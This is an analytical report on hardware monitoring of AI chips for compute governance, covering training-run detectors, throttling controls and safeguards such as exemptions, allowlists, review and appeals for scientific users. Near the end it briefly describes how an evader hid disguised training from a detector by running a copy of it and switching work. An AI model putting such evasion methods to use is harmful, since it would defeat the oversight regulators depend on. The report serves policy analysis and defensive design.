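# Exemptions, allowlists and appeals for scientific users when AI chips are monitored

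## How chip monitoring could restrict scientific computing by mistake

AI accelerators are processors that carry out many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. Companies use thousands of them at a time to train AI models, which means repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers to improve its output. Research centres use the same chips to simulate the climate, molecules and other physical systems. Under several proposals for governing AI, accelerators or devices attached to them would report large training runs to an outside body or slow runs that break a rule. Such a scheme could mistake a simulation for training and slow it too. Exempting registered facilities, allowlisting declared workloads, requiring human review before a slowdown and allowing appeals might limit the harm. No such scheme appears to be in operation, so the evidence for and against each safeguard is indirect.

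### Reporting, verification and enforcement

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip, or attached to it, that reports, verifies or limits the chip's use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) extends the term to network cards and switches, and notes that some mechanisms would need only new firmware or drivers. Ordinary products already contain such functions. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications. As a warning, it cites the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a back door through which officials could read private data.

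Reporting gives an outside body some information about what a chip is doing, such as its power draw or the number of operations it has performed. Verification checks an operator's claim, such as that a run stayed under a limit, using an attestation from the chip, which is a cryptographically signed statement about what the hardware is or what it is running. Enforcement changes what the chip can do, by slowing it, stopping it or keeping it out of a large cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts twenty proposed mechanisms by these three functions, calling the first "monitoring", and rates how close each mechanism is to use. It rates software that classifies workloads for a cooperative cloud provider as deployable now, and tamper-resistant operation counters and built-in off-switches as still needing research.

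Some kinds of enforcement could slow science without identifying what a job is. CNAS describes a cap on fast communication between chips that would stop buyers from building clusters large enough for frontier training while leaving other high-end computing alone. Ansari found no quantitative analysis of what cap would do both, and simulations spread over thousands of chips also need fast links. CNAS also describes offline licensing, under which a chip uses up its licence as it performs operations and then "throttles or turns off". The meter would count a climate model's operations like any others. A scientific centre that used up its licence would have no mistaken identification to contest and would need an exemption or a larger licence.

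### Why rules aim at large training runs

The most capable models have come from very large training runs, which few organisations can afford. O'Gara and colleagues argue for aiming hardware mechanisms at the handful of developers that each spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more and typically use over 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, not at startups or academic researchers. Training is also easier to control than later use. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can afterwards run on a few. A state would also struggle to prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

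Lawmakers have therefore set thresholds based on the total number of operations used to train a model. Until it was revoked in January 2025, US Executive Order 14110, which O'Gara and colleagues cite, required developers to report systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

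Most scientific jobs fall far below either figure. Suppose an accelerator sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for a recent data-centre chip. Ten thousand of them would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations. A simulation using 256 of them for ten days would perform about 9 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26. A regulator with a trustworthy count could dismiss that simulation without asking what it computed. But Ansari rates trustworthy counters as unready, and a developer could split one large run into many smaller jobs, so a regulator has some reason to look at jobs well below the threshold.

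Chip monitoring can cover scientific centres because of the hardware they own. Under the regime that Barnett analyses, governments would move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres. O'Gara and colleagues expect little disturbance outside AI development because high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. That percentage compares accelerators with all other chips, including those in household appliances, so it doesn't show how much accelerator time goes to science. Weather models, molecular dynamics and plasma physics all repeat the same arithmetic over millions of grid cells or particles, which parallel processors do well.

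Simulations can resemble AI training in their telemetry, which includes readings such as power draw, memory use and data traffic that describe a chip's activity without showing its code or data. In a training run, the chips repeatedly process a batch of examples, work out corrections, exchange them and update the model. In a simulation, they repeatedly compute forces or flows for one time step, then exchange results along the boundaries between chips. Either workload can keep the arithmetic units busy with dense calculation, hold power high for days and send data between chips at regular intervals. Ansari concludes that power monitoring alone cannot separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. However, what monitoring can distinguish depends heavily on the instrument. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo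 and Kulp (2026) clamped a fast current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They found that the model update at the end of each training cycle leaves a quieter interval with its own frequency pattern.

### From a telemetry reading to a slowed simulation

Chip monitoring could, for example, slow a simulation of a protein in water running on 256 accelerators at a university computing centre. The steps that could slow it come from separate prototypes and proposals, and a real scheme might arrange them differently.

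Monitoring software first collects telemetry. The prototype in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reads nine counters from each chip once a second. They measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host computer. Reading them does not measurably slow the job.

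The readings then go to a training detector, a program that uses telemetry to judge whether a chip is training an AI model. Rahman and Tajdari's detector takes 30 seconds of readings at a time and summarises them in features such as average power and how regularly the signal repeats. From these features, 400 decision trees together produce a probability that the chip is training. The trees learned from labelled recordings of 1,404 runs, 65 of which were scientific codes. The detector can only classify the protein simulation by whether its readings are more like those of the training runs or those of the other runs.

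A flag is a detector's report that a job appears to be restricted training. Whether the simulation is flagged depends on the chosen threshold. If the detector estimates the probability of training at 0.7, a threshold of 0.6 produces a flag and a threshold of 0.8 does not. Rahman and Tajdari, whose detector had a false-positive rate of about 3 percent, observe that a regulator searching for covert training would accept more false positives to miss fewer cases, while a cloud company would set a higher threshold to avoid wrongly flagging its customers. A scheme can also wait for repeated evidence. The monitor in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows look wrong. This filters out brief anomalies, but it would do little for a simulation that repeats one training-like pattern for ten days.

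A person or program must then decide how to respond to the flag. Escalation is the fixed sequence of steps from a flag to a restriction, with a person or body responsible for each. It might run from the centre's own staff to the chip maker and then to a regulator. It could also be much shorter. Rahman and Tajdari raise the possibility of pairing workload classification with hardware that limits the performance of targeted applications, so that a flag would lead automatically to a restriction, with no separate decision.

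The last step is throttling, or deliberately slowing a chip or a job without shutting it off. Ansari describes an offline-licensing scheme, from a report by the research organisation RAND, in which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 percent of its performance. If a regulator withheld licences in response to the flag, a ten-day simulation would take a thousand days. Throttling only a few of the 256 chips could delay the simulation nearly as much, because in a tightly coupled simulation every chip waits at each time step for its neighbours' results.

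### Where the four safeguards would act

A registered-facility exemption spares an approved computing centre some or all monitoring or enforcement because of who runs it and how. It applies from the start, so the centre's chips either send no telemetry or send it but cannot be slowed down in response. The exemption covers everything the centre runs, including work it should not be running.

A declared-workload allowlist is a list of declared programs or jobs that may run without triggering enforcement. The list can be given to the detector as input, or used afterwards to cancel flags on jobs that match an entry. Researchers running a protein simulation, for example, have to declare it before they start.

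If a person must review each flag before chips are throttled, a flagged simulation keeps running at full speed until the reviewer reaches a decision. The reviewer might look at the job's records and question the computing centre. Whoever employs the reviewers bears the cost, and the regulator can't stop a real violation as quickly.

An appeal is a request that someone other than the first decision-maker reconsider a restriction or a refused exemption. In the protein simulation example, the appeal comes after the chips have been throttled, so a successful one restores their speed but cannot recover the lost weeks. A centre could also appeal earlier if a regulator refused its registration.

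Of these, the allowlist depends most directly on the monitoring technology, and Kimpson's experiment shows one way it can go wrong. His detector is trained only on recordings of declared work, in this case an idle chip and a chip running a finished language model, and it flags whatever looks different. When he left out the idle recordings, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the declared idle time. These alarms occurred because the list was incomplete, even though an idle chip looks nothing like one used for training. A scientific centre whose users keep changing their codes would face the same problem, and might also face it when an old code runs at a new scale. An allowlist based on attestation would not need to match patterns, because the chip itself would identify the program. But according to Ansari, current implementations on accelerators do not cover jobs that span several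 chips, as large simulations do.

### Wrong flags and overbroad rules

Scientists could make two easily confused complaints about a monitoring scheme. The first is that the detector reported training when none took place, as with the protein simulation. The second is that the detector correctly reported training that the rule should not restrict. For example, a climate institute might be flagged for training a neural network on decades of weather records, and object that nobody meant to restrict that sort of work.

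A flag is wrong when the rule does not restrict the flagged work, so identifying a wrong flag sometimes requires checking the rule's wording as well as the telemetry. Barnett argues that a restrictive regime should still permit some training, such as runs with small compute budgets or in narrow, safe domains. If the rule includes that permission, a flag on the institute's weather network is wrong, even though the institute did train it. If the rule instead restricts all training above some size and the network exceeds it, the flag is correct, but the rule may be too broad.

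Better detectors reduce wrong flags on simulations, but they don't help a researcher whose training the rule forbids, and they make that training more likely to be caught. A reviewer who can establish only what ran on the chips will release the protein simulation but uphold the restriction on the weather network. Appeals have the same limit unless the appeal body can also consider whether the rule should apply. A facility exemption can help with both problems because it doesn't depend on what the job was. An allowlist can too, if the people who maintain it are willing to include training jobs. The evidence on the four safeguards is mainly about wrong flags.

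### What exists at the end of 2026

Workload monitoring for AI governance so far exists only as proposals and prototypes. Gargiulo and Kulp worked with one accelerator, as did Kimpson. Rahman and Tajdari covered nine Nvidia chip models, in machines with at most eight chips. These set-ups are much smaller than those for a simulation on hundreds of accelerators, where traffic between machines is part of the workload's pattern.

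US legislation has moved faster, but it concerns where chips are. The committee version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a mechanism for verifying whether anyone has illegally diverted them. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), which was published before any House vote. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November applies according to who a data centre's customers are. It covers centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim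 Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Data centres must investigate who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Checks on a chip's location or ownership can burden a scientific centre, but they cannot misclassify a climate model as a training run, because they do not examine the workload. News coverage of these measures in November and early December 2026 mentions no government that has adopted workload monitoring. A government may still have done so, since the press could easily miss a small pilot or a classified programme.

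## Experiments on detecting AI training and slowing chips

Rahman and Tajdari provide the best evidence on how often a training detector would flag scientific work by mistake. They report a false-positive rate of about 3 percent, but this is an average over many kinds of work, of which science is only a small part. Research on slowing chips has a similar gap, because its main test outside AI used six small sample programs.

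### How Rahman and Tajdari tested their detector

Rahman and Tajdari tested nine chip models, ranging from a laptop graphics card to the B200 data-centre accelerator. Of the 1,404 runs, 867 trained AI models, and the researchers tried to disguise the training in 421 of those. Another 352 runs were inference, which means using a finished model, for example to generate text or transcribe speech. The remaining 185 runs involved no machine learning: 65 scientific codes, 36 cryptocurrency-mining jobs, 36 rendering or video jobs, 34 recordings of idle chips and 14 miscellaneous jobs. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each.

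The detector summarises each of its overlapping 30-second windows in 166 features. These include simple statistics, how closely the power draw resembles what it was five seconds earlier, and how fast memory use is growing. The researchers divided the runs into five groups and tested the detector on each group after training it on the other four. They kept all the windows from a run in the same group, so the detector could not score well just by recognising runs it had trained on.

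They scored the detector on windows, not on whole jobs:

| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows that the detector classified correctly | 98.21% |
| Recall | Share of training windows that it flagged | 98.90% |
| False-positive rate | Share of non-training windows that it flagged | 3.06% |
| Precision | Share of flagged windows in which training really took place | 97.39% |

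A regulator looking for hidden training cares most about recall, but everyone else who uses the chips cares most about the false-positive rate, which was about one in 33 non-training windows. Accuracy and precision also depend on the mix of jobs. Training made up 62 percent of these runs, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong at a centre that trains few models.

### What the false-positive rate leaves open

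The scientific codes accounted for 65 of the 537 non-training runs, or 12 percent, and most of the others were inference. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate for the scientific runs. If they also supplied 12 percent of the non-training windows, then given the overall rate, theirs could be anywhere from zero to about 25 percent, depending on how many of the wrong flags fell on them. The project's repository contains the source code of the workloads, so another group could rerun the scientific ones and measure the rate directly.

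Even that measurement would cover only simple programs. The paper's examples are fast Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies, and n-body simulations, which compute the forces among a set of particles. A climate model combines many such calculations, pauses to write results to disk, and may run for weeks, so three minutes of a single calculation is a poor sample of its behavior.

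Scoring by window also does not show how the errors are distributed across jobs. A rate of 3 percent could come from brief mistakes scattered over every job, or from a few jobs that the detector misreads nearly all the time. Waiting for repeated alarms, as Kimpson's monitor does, would help only with the brief mistakes. Lengthening the window made little difference in this experiment, as accuracy stayed between 98.2 and 99.0 percent for windows from 15 seconds to two minutes.

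The detector's design suggests that the simulations most at risk of being flagged are large ones that fill the chip's memory and keep its power draw high. The version that Rahman and Tajdari propose for actual use works in two stages. The first classifies a job as machine learning or not, relying heavily on how much memory the job occupies, how much power it draws and how steadily it uses the chip's matrix-multiplication units. If the job is classified as machine learning, another set of decision trees labels it as training or inference. Those trees were trained only on recordings of training and inference, so a simulation that passed for machine learning in the first stage would be wrongly labelled as one or the other, and one of those labels produces a flag.

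Rahman and Tajdari also give a physical reason to expect detection to work. Calculating the corrections to a model takes about twice as much computation as running the model forward, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as inference on it. This is a good reason to expect training to differ from inference, but it doesn't separate training from simulation, because a simulation can use any amount of energy.

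The researchers tested the detector on unfamiliar work by leaving one undisguised workload at a time out of its training data. Its accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6 percent. When they left out a whole chip model instead, accuracy on that model was at least 99.4 percent. A new program is therefore a bigger problem for this detector than a new chip, provided that the training data cover a good range of hardware. But the 97.6 percent is an average over training, inference and everything else, so accuracy could be much lower for some kinds of simulation.

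Rahman and Tajdari report 100 percent accuracy on new, undisguised runs when the detector's training data include the same chip models. This is hard to reconcile with their main test, where only training runs were disguised, so every wrong flag must have fallen on an undisguised job. The two tests may have counted differently, or the detector may flag ordinary work more readily once it has learned from training runs that imitate it. Disguised runs are harder to detect, so a regulator would want examples of them in the detector's training data, but including them might cause more scientific jobs to be wrongly flagged. The paper does not measure this effect.

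The experiment also did not go beyond a single machine with eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect training across many machines to remain distinctive because large training runs need so much communication, but large simulations also communicate heavily, and nobody has tested this detector on one. All nine chip models came from Nvidia, whereas Frontier, one of the largest American supercomputers for open science, uses AMD accelerators. A scheme that covered such machines would need a detector built on AMD's counters, with its own error rates.

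### Why one number is not enough

A regulator might prefer a rule that anyone could check to a detector with 400 decision trees. One candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from memory:

arithmetic intensity = operations performed ÷ bytes moved

Adding two long lists of numbers has very low intensity, because each addition requires reading two numbers and writing one. Multiplying large matrices has high intensity, because the chip can use each number many times after loading it. Training is mostly matrix multiplication, so a simple rule could flag any job whose intensity is in the range typical of training.

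Rahman and Tajdari tested such a rule on an Nvidia H100 with 286 configurations of AI inference, varying the model, the number of inputs handled at once and the numerical precision. In 101 configurations, or 35 percent, the intensity fell in the training range although no training took place. When a language model read a long prompt at full precision, its intensity matched that of training almost exactly. The researchers chose difficult configurations to probe the rule's limits, so 35 percent is not an estimate for everyday inference.

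The sweep included no scientific programs, so it gives no rate for them either. A fixed rule would probably treat some sciences very differently from others. Many weather and fluid codes perform only a few operations on each value they load, which would put them well below the training range. Some quantum-chemistry codes spend most of their time multiplying large matrices, so they would be much more likely to fall inside it.

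Patterns over time identify training better than averages do, because two jobs with the same average can behave differently from moment to moment. A chip's activity rises and falls with demand when it is processing users' questions, but follows a regular cycle during training. Features such as periodicity capture this difference.

But simulations also have a regular rhythm. A detector that takes one reading a second cannot resolve cycles shorter than two seconds, and a step in a molecular simulation may take a few milliseconds. The detector can therefore use only slower changes, such as the growth of memory use at the start or a pause to save results. Gargiulo and Kulp's electric-current probe captured much quicker patterns. It might distinguish simulation steps from training cycles more reliably, but they have not established a false-positive rate for a scientific centre.

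### Choosing the threshold for a flag

The best threshold depends on the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the chip is training, *M* the cost of missing a restricted training run and *W* the cost of a wrong flag. Leaving the job alone has an expected cost of *pM*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *M*).

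A regulator that considers a missed run 19 times as harmful as a wrong flag should flag any run the detector scores above 0.05. A cloud company that considers a wrong flag four times as harmful as a missed run, because it might lose a customer, should flag only runs scored above 0.8. According to Rahman and Tajdari, both could use the same detector without retraining it.

When a simulation is wrongly flagged, the main harm is the researchers' lost time, which neither the cloud company nor the regulator bears. The cloud company at least has a commercial reason to care about it. A regulator that counts only its own losses would set *W* too low and flag too many jobs, unless the rules require it to count the researchers' losses too.

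The probabilities also need adjusting for how common training is where the detector is used. If they are accurate for an even mix of training and other work, then at a centre where only one job in 20 is training, a reading of 0.7 would mean about an 11 percent chance that the job is training. The paper gives error rates for only one setting of the detector, so we can't calculate how many more simulations a cautious regulator would flag by lowering the threshold to 0.05.

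### Telemetry from shared computing centres

Computing centres had been classifying jobs by their telemetry for years, to find wasteful jobs and schedule machines better, before anyone proposed using telemetry to govern AI. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from a cluster at MIT and invited other researchers to identify the jobs from about a minute of chip readings. The readings covered much the same measures as Rahman and Tajdari's, including utilisation, memory, temperature and power, but were taken about nine times a second.

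Every labelled job trained a neural network, and the task was to identify which of 26 network designs the job used. The best classifier that Tang and colleagues tried was right 93 percent of the time, which is impressive for seven sensors that reveal nothing about code or data. This figure may be somewhat too high, because chips working on the same job produce very similar recordings, and the researchers do not say whether they kept recordings from the same job together when they divided the data into training and test sets.

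The best accuracy was 93 percent when the minute came from the middle of a job, but only 83 percent when it was the job's first minute. Tang and colleagues suggest that jobs of all kinds begin by loading and preparing data in much the same way. If that is also true of simulations, a monitor that classified jobs as soon as they started would make more mistakes than one that waited.

The labelled jobs in Tang and colleagues' work were all machine learning, though they intended to add scientific applications later. The work therefore doesn't show that telemetry can separate machine learning from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence of this. Rahman and Tajdari also cite *Classifying HPC and Machine Learning Workloads from System Telemetry*, by Weakley and colleagues (HPC stands for high-performance computing). Judging by its title, this paper addresses the question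 much more directly, but Rahman and Tajdari report none of its error rates.

There is better evidence that scientific programs have recognisable patterns of their own. Ates (2018) describes Taxonomist, a classifier that identifies programs on a supercomputer from routine monitoring data. It was nearly perfect in tests that included standard benchmarks, cryptocurrency miners and more than 50,000 runs of users' programs on a production supercomputer over six months. It could also identify a familiar program running with new inputs.

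Unlike a training detector, Taxonomist identifies which program is running rather than whether it trains a model. But it can also label a program as unknown, which would be valuable to scientists. Rahman and Tajdari's detector has to place every job in one of its existing categories, even when the job fits none of them well. If it could label jobs as unknown, a centre's staff could look into an unfamiliar simulation before anyone treated it as training.

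Scientific computing centres could supply the recordings needed to test training detectors properly on scientific work. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, 2026) studies the jobs that users actually run on accelerators. Some of the researchers work at NERSC, a US government computing centre for scientists. If such a centre labelled its recordings by program and ran a training detector on them, it could report how often the detector flags each kind of simulation, including in jobs that use hundreds of chips.

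### Slowing AI more than other work

The harm from wrongly flagging a simulation depends on how much the control then slows it. If throttling cuts the simulation's speed by 80 percent, a ten-day run takes 50 days. If it cuts the speed by only 20 percent, the run takes 12.5 days. A control that slows AI much more than other work would therefore reduce the harm from mistakes, even if the detector were no more accurate.

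Rahman and Tajdari would pair their detector with performance-limiting hardware, for which they cite *Differential Architecture*, a forthcoming paper by anonymous researchers. The important result for scientists would be how much this hardware slows applications that nobody is targeting, but Rahman and Tajdari quote no figures for that. They list the paper as due to appear at the 2026 International Symposium on Computer Architecture. The programme posted before the conference (ISCA, 2026) contains no paper with that title, though the paper may have appeared under a different title.

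*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes controls that slow inference. They are meant for a different danger, an AI model that misbehaves while running, but they would work with any detection method as long as the command to throttle reaches the chip securely. Ma and Forzani tested the controls in software that simulates an Nvidia A100 accelerator cycle by cycle, and no physical chip contains them yet.

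All four controls restrict memory, because AI models need a constant supply of data. Three act on the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares. The fourth acts on the small, fast memory inside each of the chip's cores. A language model first reads the prompt and then generates the answer one piece at a time, and the controls affect these two phases differently. The table gives the loss of speed when each resource falls to an eighth of normal, or when delay rises eightfold.

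| Control | Loss of speed, reading the prompt | Loss of speed, generating the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller L2 cache | 80% | 3% |
| Longer L2 delay | 3% | 80% |
| Slower L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer simultaneous accesses to core memory | 63% | 17% |

Ma and Forzani did not test training. Training, like reading a prompt, multiplies large matrices, so the longer delay would probably have little effect on it and the other three controls would probably work. But training also computes corrections and exchanges them between chips, and the simulation included neither step.

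The controls would be cheap to build, since each needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage elements, a tiny addition to a chip of this size. The slowest takes about 80,000 clock cycles to reach its full effect, or roughly 57 microseconds on an A100. (The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.) A computing centre would have no time to object between the command and the slowdown, so any human check would have to come before the command.

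Ma and Forzani also tested each control on six non-AI programs from Nvidia's code samples, covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the AI workloads. Restricting core memory was also selective, except on one program, FDTD3d. The paper plots the performance losses but doesn't give percentages.

That exception may be the most important of the six results for scientists. FDTD3d updates each cell of a three-dimensional grid using the values in neighbouring cells. Programs that simulate weather, earthquakes and electromagnetic waves often work the same way, and many keep the neighbouring values in core memory for speed. A regulator that chose this control could slow many of these simulations along with the AI.

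The good results for the cache controls may not carry over to production codes either. Ma and Forzani ran the sample programs with their default settings, and small programs need little cache. A program whose data fit into the remaining eighth of the cache would lose no speed, while a full-scale simulation that depends on the whole cache could slow down sharply. They also tested only one control at a time on these programs. For AI workloads, some combinations, such as a smaller cache with slower main memory, caused a greater loss than the separate effects would predict. The same might happen to a simulation that needs both a large cache and fast memory.

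Simpler methods of throttling offer scientists less protection. When Ma and Forzani switched off some of the chip's cores, nearly every program slowed down. They rejected lowering clock speeds as a main control because it affects all kinds of work. Chips can already lower their clock speeds to save power, so a government in a hurry might well start with that method. A wrongly flagged simulation would then be slowed as much, or nearly as much, as a real training run.

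## Calculating the cost of wrong flags and of reviewing them

The number of simulations a monitoring scheme would slow by mistake depends partly on the base rate, the share of monitored jobs that are restricted training. If restricted training is rare enough, even an accurate detector will raise more wrong flags than correct ones, because it checks far more legitimate jobs than restricted ones.

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, both counted in jobs. Then

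chance that a flag is correct = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

The first part is the share of all jobs that the detector flags correctly, and the second is the share that it flags, whether correctly or not.

Suppose a regulator monitors computing centres that together run 20,000 jobs a month, 20 of which are restricted training. These job counts are hypothetical, but the error rates come from Rahman and Tajdari, who measured 98.9 percent recall and a 3.06 percent false-positive rate on 30-second windows. Applying those rates to whole jobs assumes that the detector judges each job once. It would then flag nearly all 20 restricted jobs and about 611 of the 19,980 others. About 3 percent of the 631 flags would be correct, compared with 97 percent in the original experiment, where most of the runs were training.

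The same problem occurs wherever an organisation screens many people for a rare offence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of testing 10,000 employees of US security agencies, 10 of them spies, the same base rate as in the chip example. A test that caught eight of the spies would also implicate about 1,600 loyal employees, even if it were more accurate than the council thought polygraphs could be in practice. The council found that the base rate affects the number of loyal employees implicated for each spy caught far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does. It advised agencies to treat a positive result only as a reason to investigate further.

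Better detectors would help, but the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, roughly a thirtieth of the measured rate, for half of the flags in the chip example to be correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reaches a similar conclusion about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In its example, even a system that caught every intrusion would have to raise no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events for two-thirds of its alarms to be real.

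### Adding an allowlist, reviewers and appeals

Suppose an allowlist covers 90 percent of the legitimate jobs. The detector then wrongly flags about 61 of the remaining 1,998. But some developers will declare restricted training as something else, and how many succeed depends on how closely the scheme checks jobs against their declarations. If a quarter of the restricted jobs run under allowlisted declarations, the scheme catches only about 15 of the 20. The allowlist then prevents 550 wrong flags but lets five restricted jobs through, which is worthwhile unless a missed job does more than about 110 times as much harm as a wrong flag.

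The same calculation applies to a registered-facility exemption. If exempt centres ran half of the legitimate jobs, the number of wrong flags would fall to about 306, but the regulator would miss any restricted training at those centres.

Suppose instead that there is no allowlist and staff review all 631 flags, spending two hours on each. That takes about 1,260 hours a month, enough work for eight full-time reviewers. If each review took a whole working day, because the reviewer had to question the centre and read its job records, the regulator would need 32 reviewers.

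Reviewers who are right 95 percent of the time would clear about 580 of the wrong flags and uphold the other 31. They would also release one of the restricted jobs. The table shows the effect of each safeguard alone and of both together, assuming that every remaining flag leads to a restriction.

| Safeguard | Legitimate jobs restricted | Restricted training caught | Share of restrictions that are correct | Review hours a month |
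|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 611 | 20 | 3% | 0 |
| Allowlist | 61 | 15 | 20% | 0 |
| Review | 31 | 19 | 38% | 1,260 |
| Allowlist and review | 3 | 14 | 82% | 150 |

After review but before any appeal, about six in ten restrictions are wrong, so an appeal body should not presume that the first decision was right.

Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a reviewer's work. Someone who released every job unread would be right 97 percent of the time, more often than the careful reviewers in the example. A regulator would have to measure separately how often reviewers uphold wrong flags and how often they release restricted training. Reviewers may also start releasing everything over time. Axelsson cites studies of plant control rooms which suggest that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. In the chip example 97 percent are false, though Axelsson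 found no such experiments on computer security staff.

### When a second check repeats the first mistake

The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err on every wrong flag. HIV testing shows what can happen when that assumption fails. Clinics confirm a positive result with further tests. According to *Treatment-adjusted prevalence to assess HIV testing programmes* (Tippett Barr, Lowrance and colleagues, 2021), the World Health Organization (WHO) used to require two consecutive positives for a diagnosis in countries where at least 5 percent of adults had HIV, and three where HIV was less common. The aim was for at least 99 percent of positive diagnoses to be correct.

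Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, checked the method on 2,780 blood samples from six African sites. The first test wrongly reported HIV in 124 samples, and a second brand repeated 46 of those mistakes. If the two tests' mistakes had been unrelated, as the models behind the WHO rule assumed, the second brand's overall error rate suggests it would have repeated only about five. Another brand repeated six. When two positive results were required, between 75.8 and 100 percent of diagnoses were correct, depending on the site and the tests. Requiring three raised the range to between 98.7 and 100 percent.

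A reviewer who looks at the same power and memory readings as the detector is likely to misjudge the same simulations. If reviewers repeated 37 percent of the detector's mistakes, as the second HIV test did with the first's, they would uphold about 227 wrong flags a month instead of 31. They would do better with different evidence, such as the program's source code, its output files or the research project's records. An appeal body likewise adds little if it only rereads the reviewer's file.

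WHO has since recommended three tests everywhere, partly because HIV programmes have succeeded. As more people with HIV receive treatment, fewer of those who come for testing have an undiagnosed infection. In Malawi, the share of tests that were positive fell from 13.0 percent in 2008 to 3.1 percent in 2018. Similarly, if chip monitoring deterred most restricted training, the base rate would fall and a larger share of the remaining flags would be wrong.

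### Why long jobs are more exposed

So far the monitor has judged each job once, but a real one would keep checking. If a legitimate job undergoes *n* independent checks, then

chance of at least one wrong flag = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, a job checked 100 times has about a 96 percent chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent. Rahman and Tajdari's windows start 15 seconds apart, so a job would reach 100 checks in about 25 minutes. A ten-day simulation would be checked 57,600 times.

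False alarms also accumulate in medical screening, though over a longer period. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) analyzed almost three million mammograms. With annual three-dimensional scans, about 6.8 percent of scans produced a false alarm, and an estimated 49.6 percent of women would have at least one in ten years. The formula for independent checks gives a similar figure, 51 percent. Among women in their forties, the ten-year risk ranged from 31 percent for those with the least dense breast tissue to 67 percent for those with the most dense.

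Wrong flags on simulations would probably be much more concentrated in a few jobs, because a simulation repeats the same calculation for days and consecutive windows share half their readings. At the extreme, 3 percent of jobs would be wrongly flagged in every window and the other 97 percent would have no wrong flags.

Most schemes would fall between that extreme and fully independent errors. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) estimates the effective number of independent readings, when readings are correlated over time, by the rough rule of dividing the total by twice the time the correlation lasts. If a detector's errors persist for about ten checks, 100 checks count as only five independent ones, and the chance of a wrong flag falls from 96 to 14 percent. Pollanen devised the rule for counting coincidental matches in surveillance data, so it is only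 a guide here.

Requiring several consecutive flags protects short jobs better than long ones. If errors were independent, the chance of three wrong flags in a row would be about 0.3 percent in 100 checks and about 80 percent in the 57,600 checks of a ten-day simulation. The number of flags required would therefore have to grow with the length of the job. A simulation that the detector always misclassifies would still need an allowlist, an exemption or a person with other evidence to clear it.

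Waiting for consecutive flags also makes it easier for developers to hide training. In one of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, an evader ran a copy of the detector alongside the disguised training and switched to other work whenever the estimated probability of training reached 0.3. Such tactics escaped an earlier version of the detector up to 94 percent of the time. Developers could easily plan around a fixed number of flags in the same way. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* offers an alternative from network security, a rule that calculates how long to wait before acting on a signal when hackers are rare. In simulations, a simplified version of the rule performed better than acting after a fixed number of signals.

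### Whether to throttle before review

A regulator that has received a flag can throttle the job at once or leave it running until a reviewer decides. Let *c* be the chance that the flag is correct, *H* the harm that a restricted run does by continuing at full speed during the review, and *S* the cost of slowing a legitimate job for the same period. Throttling first is the better choice only if

*c* × *H* > (1 − *c*) × *S*.

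In the original example, about 3 percent of flags are correct (*c*), so slowing a flagged job is justified only if waiting would do at least about 31 times as much harm as slowing a legitimate job. With the allowlist, about 20 percent of flags are correct, and waiting need only do about four times as much harm.

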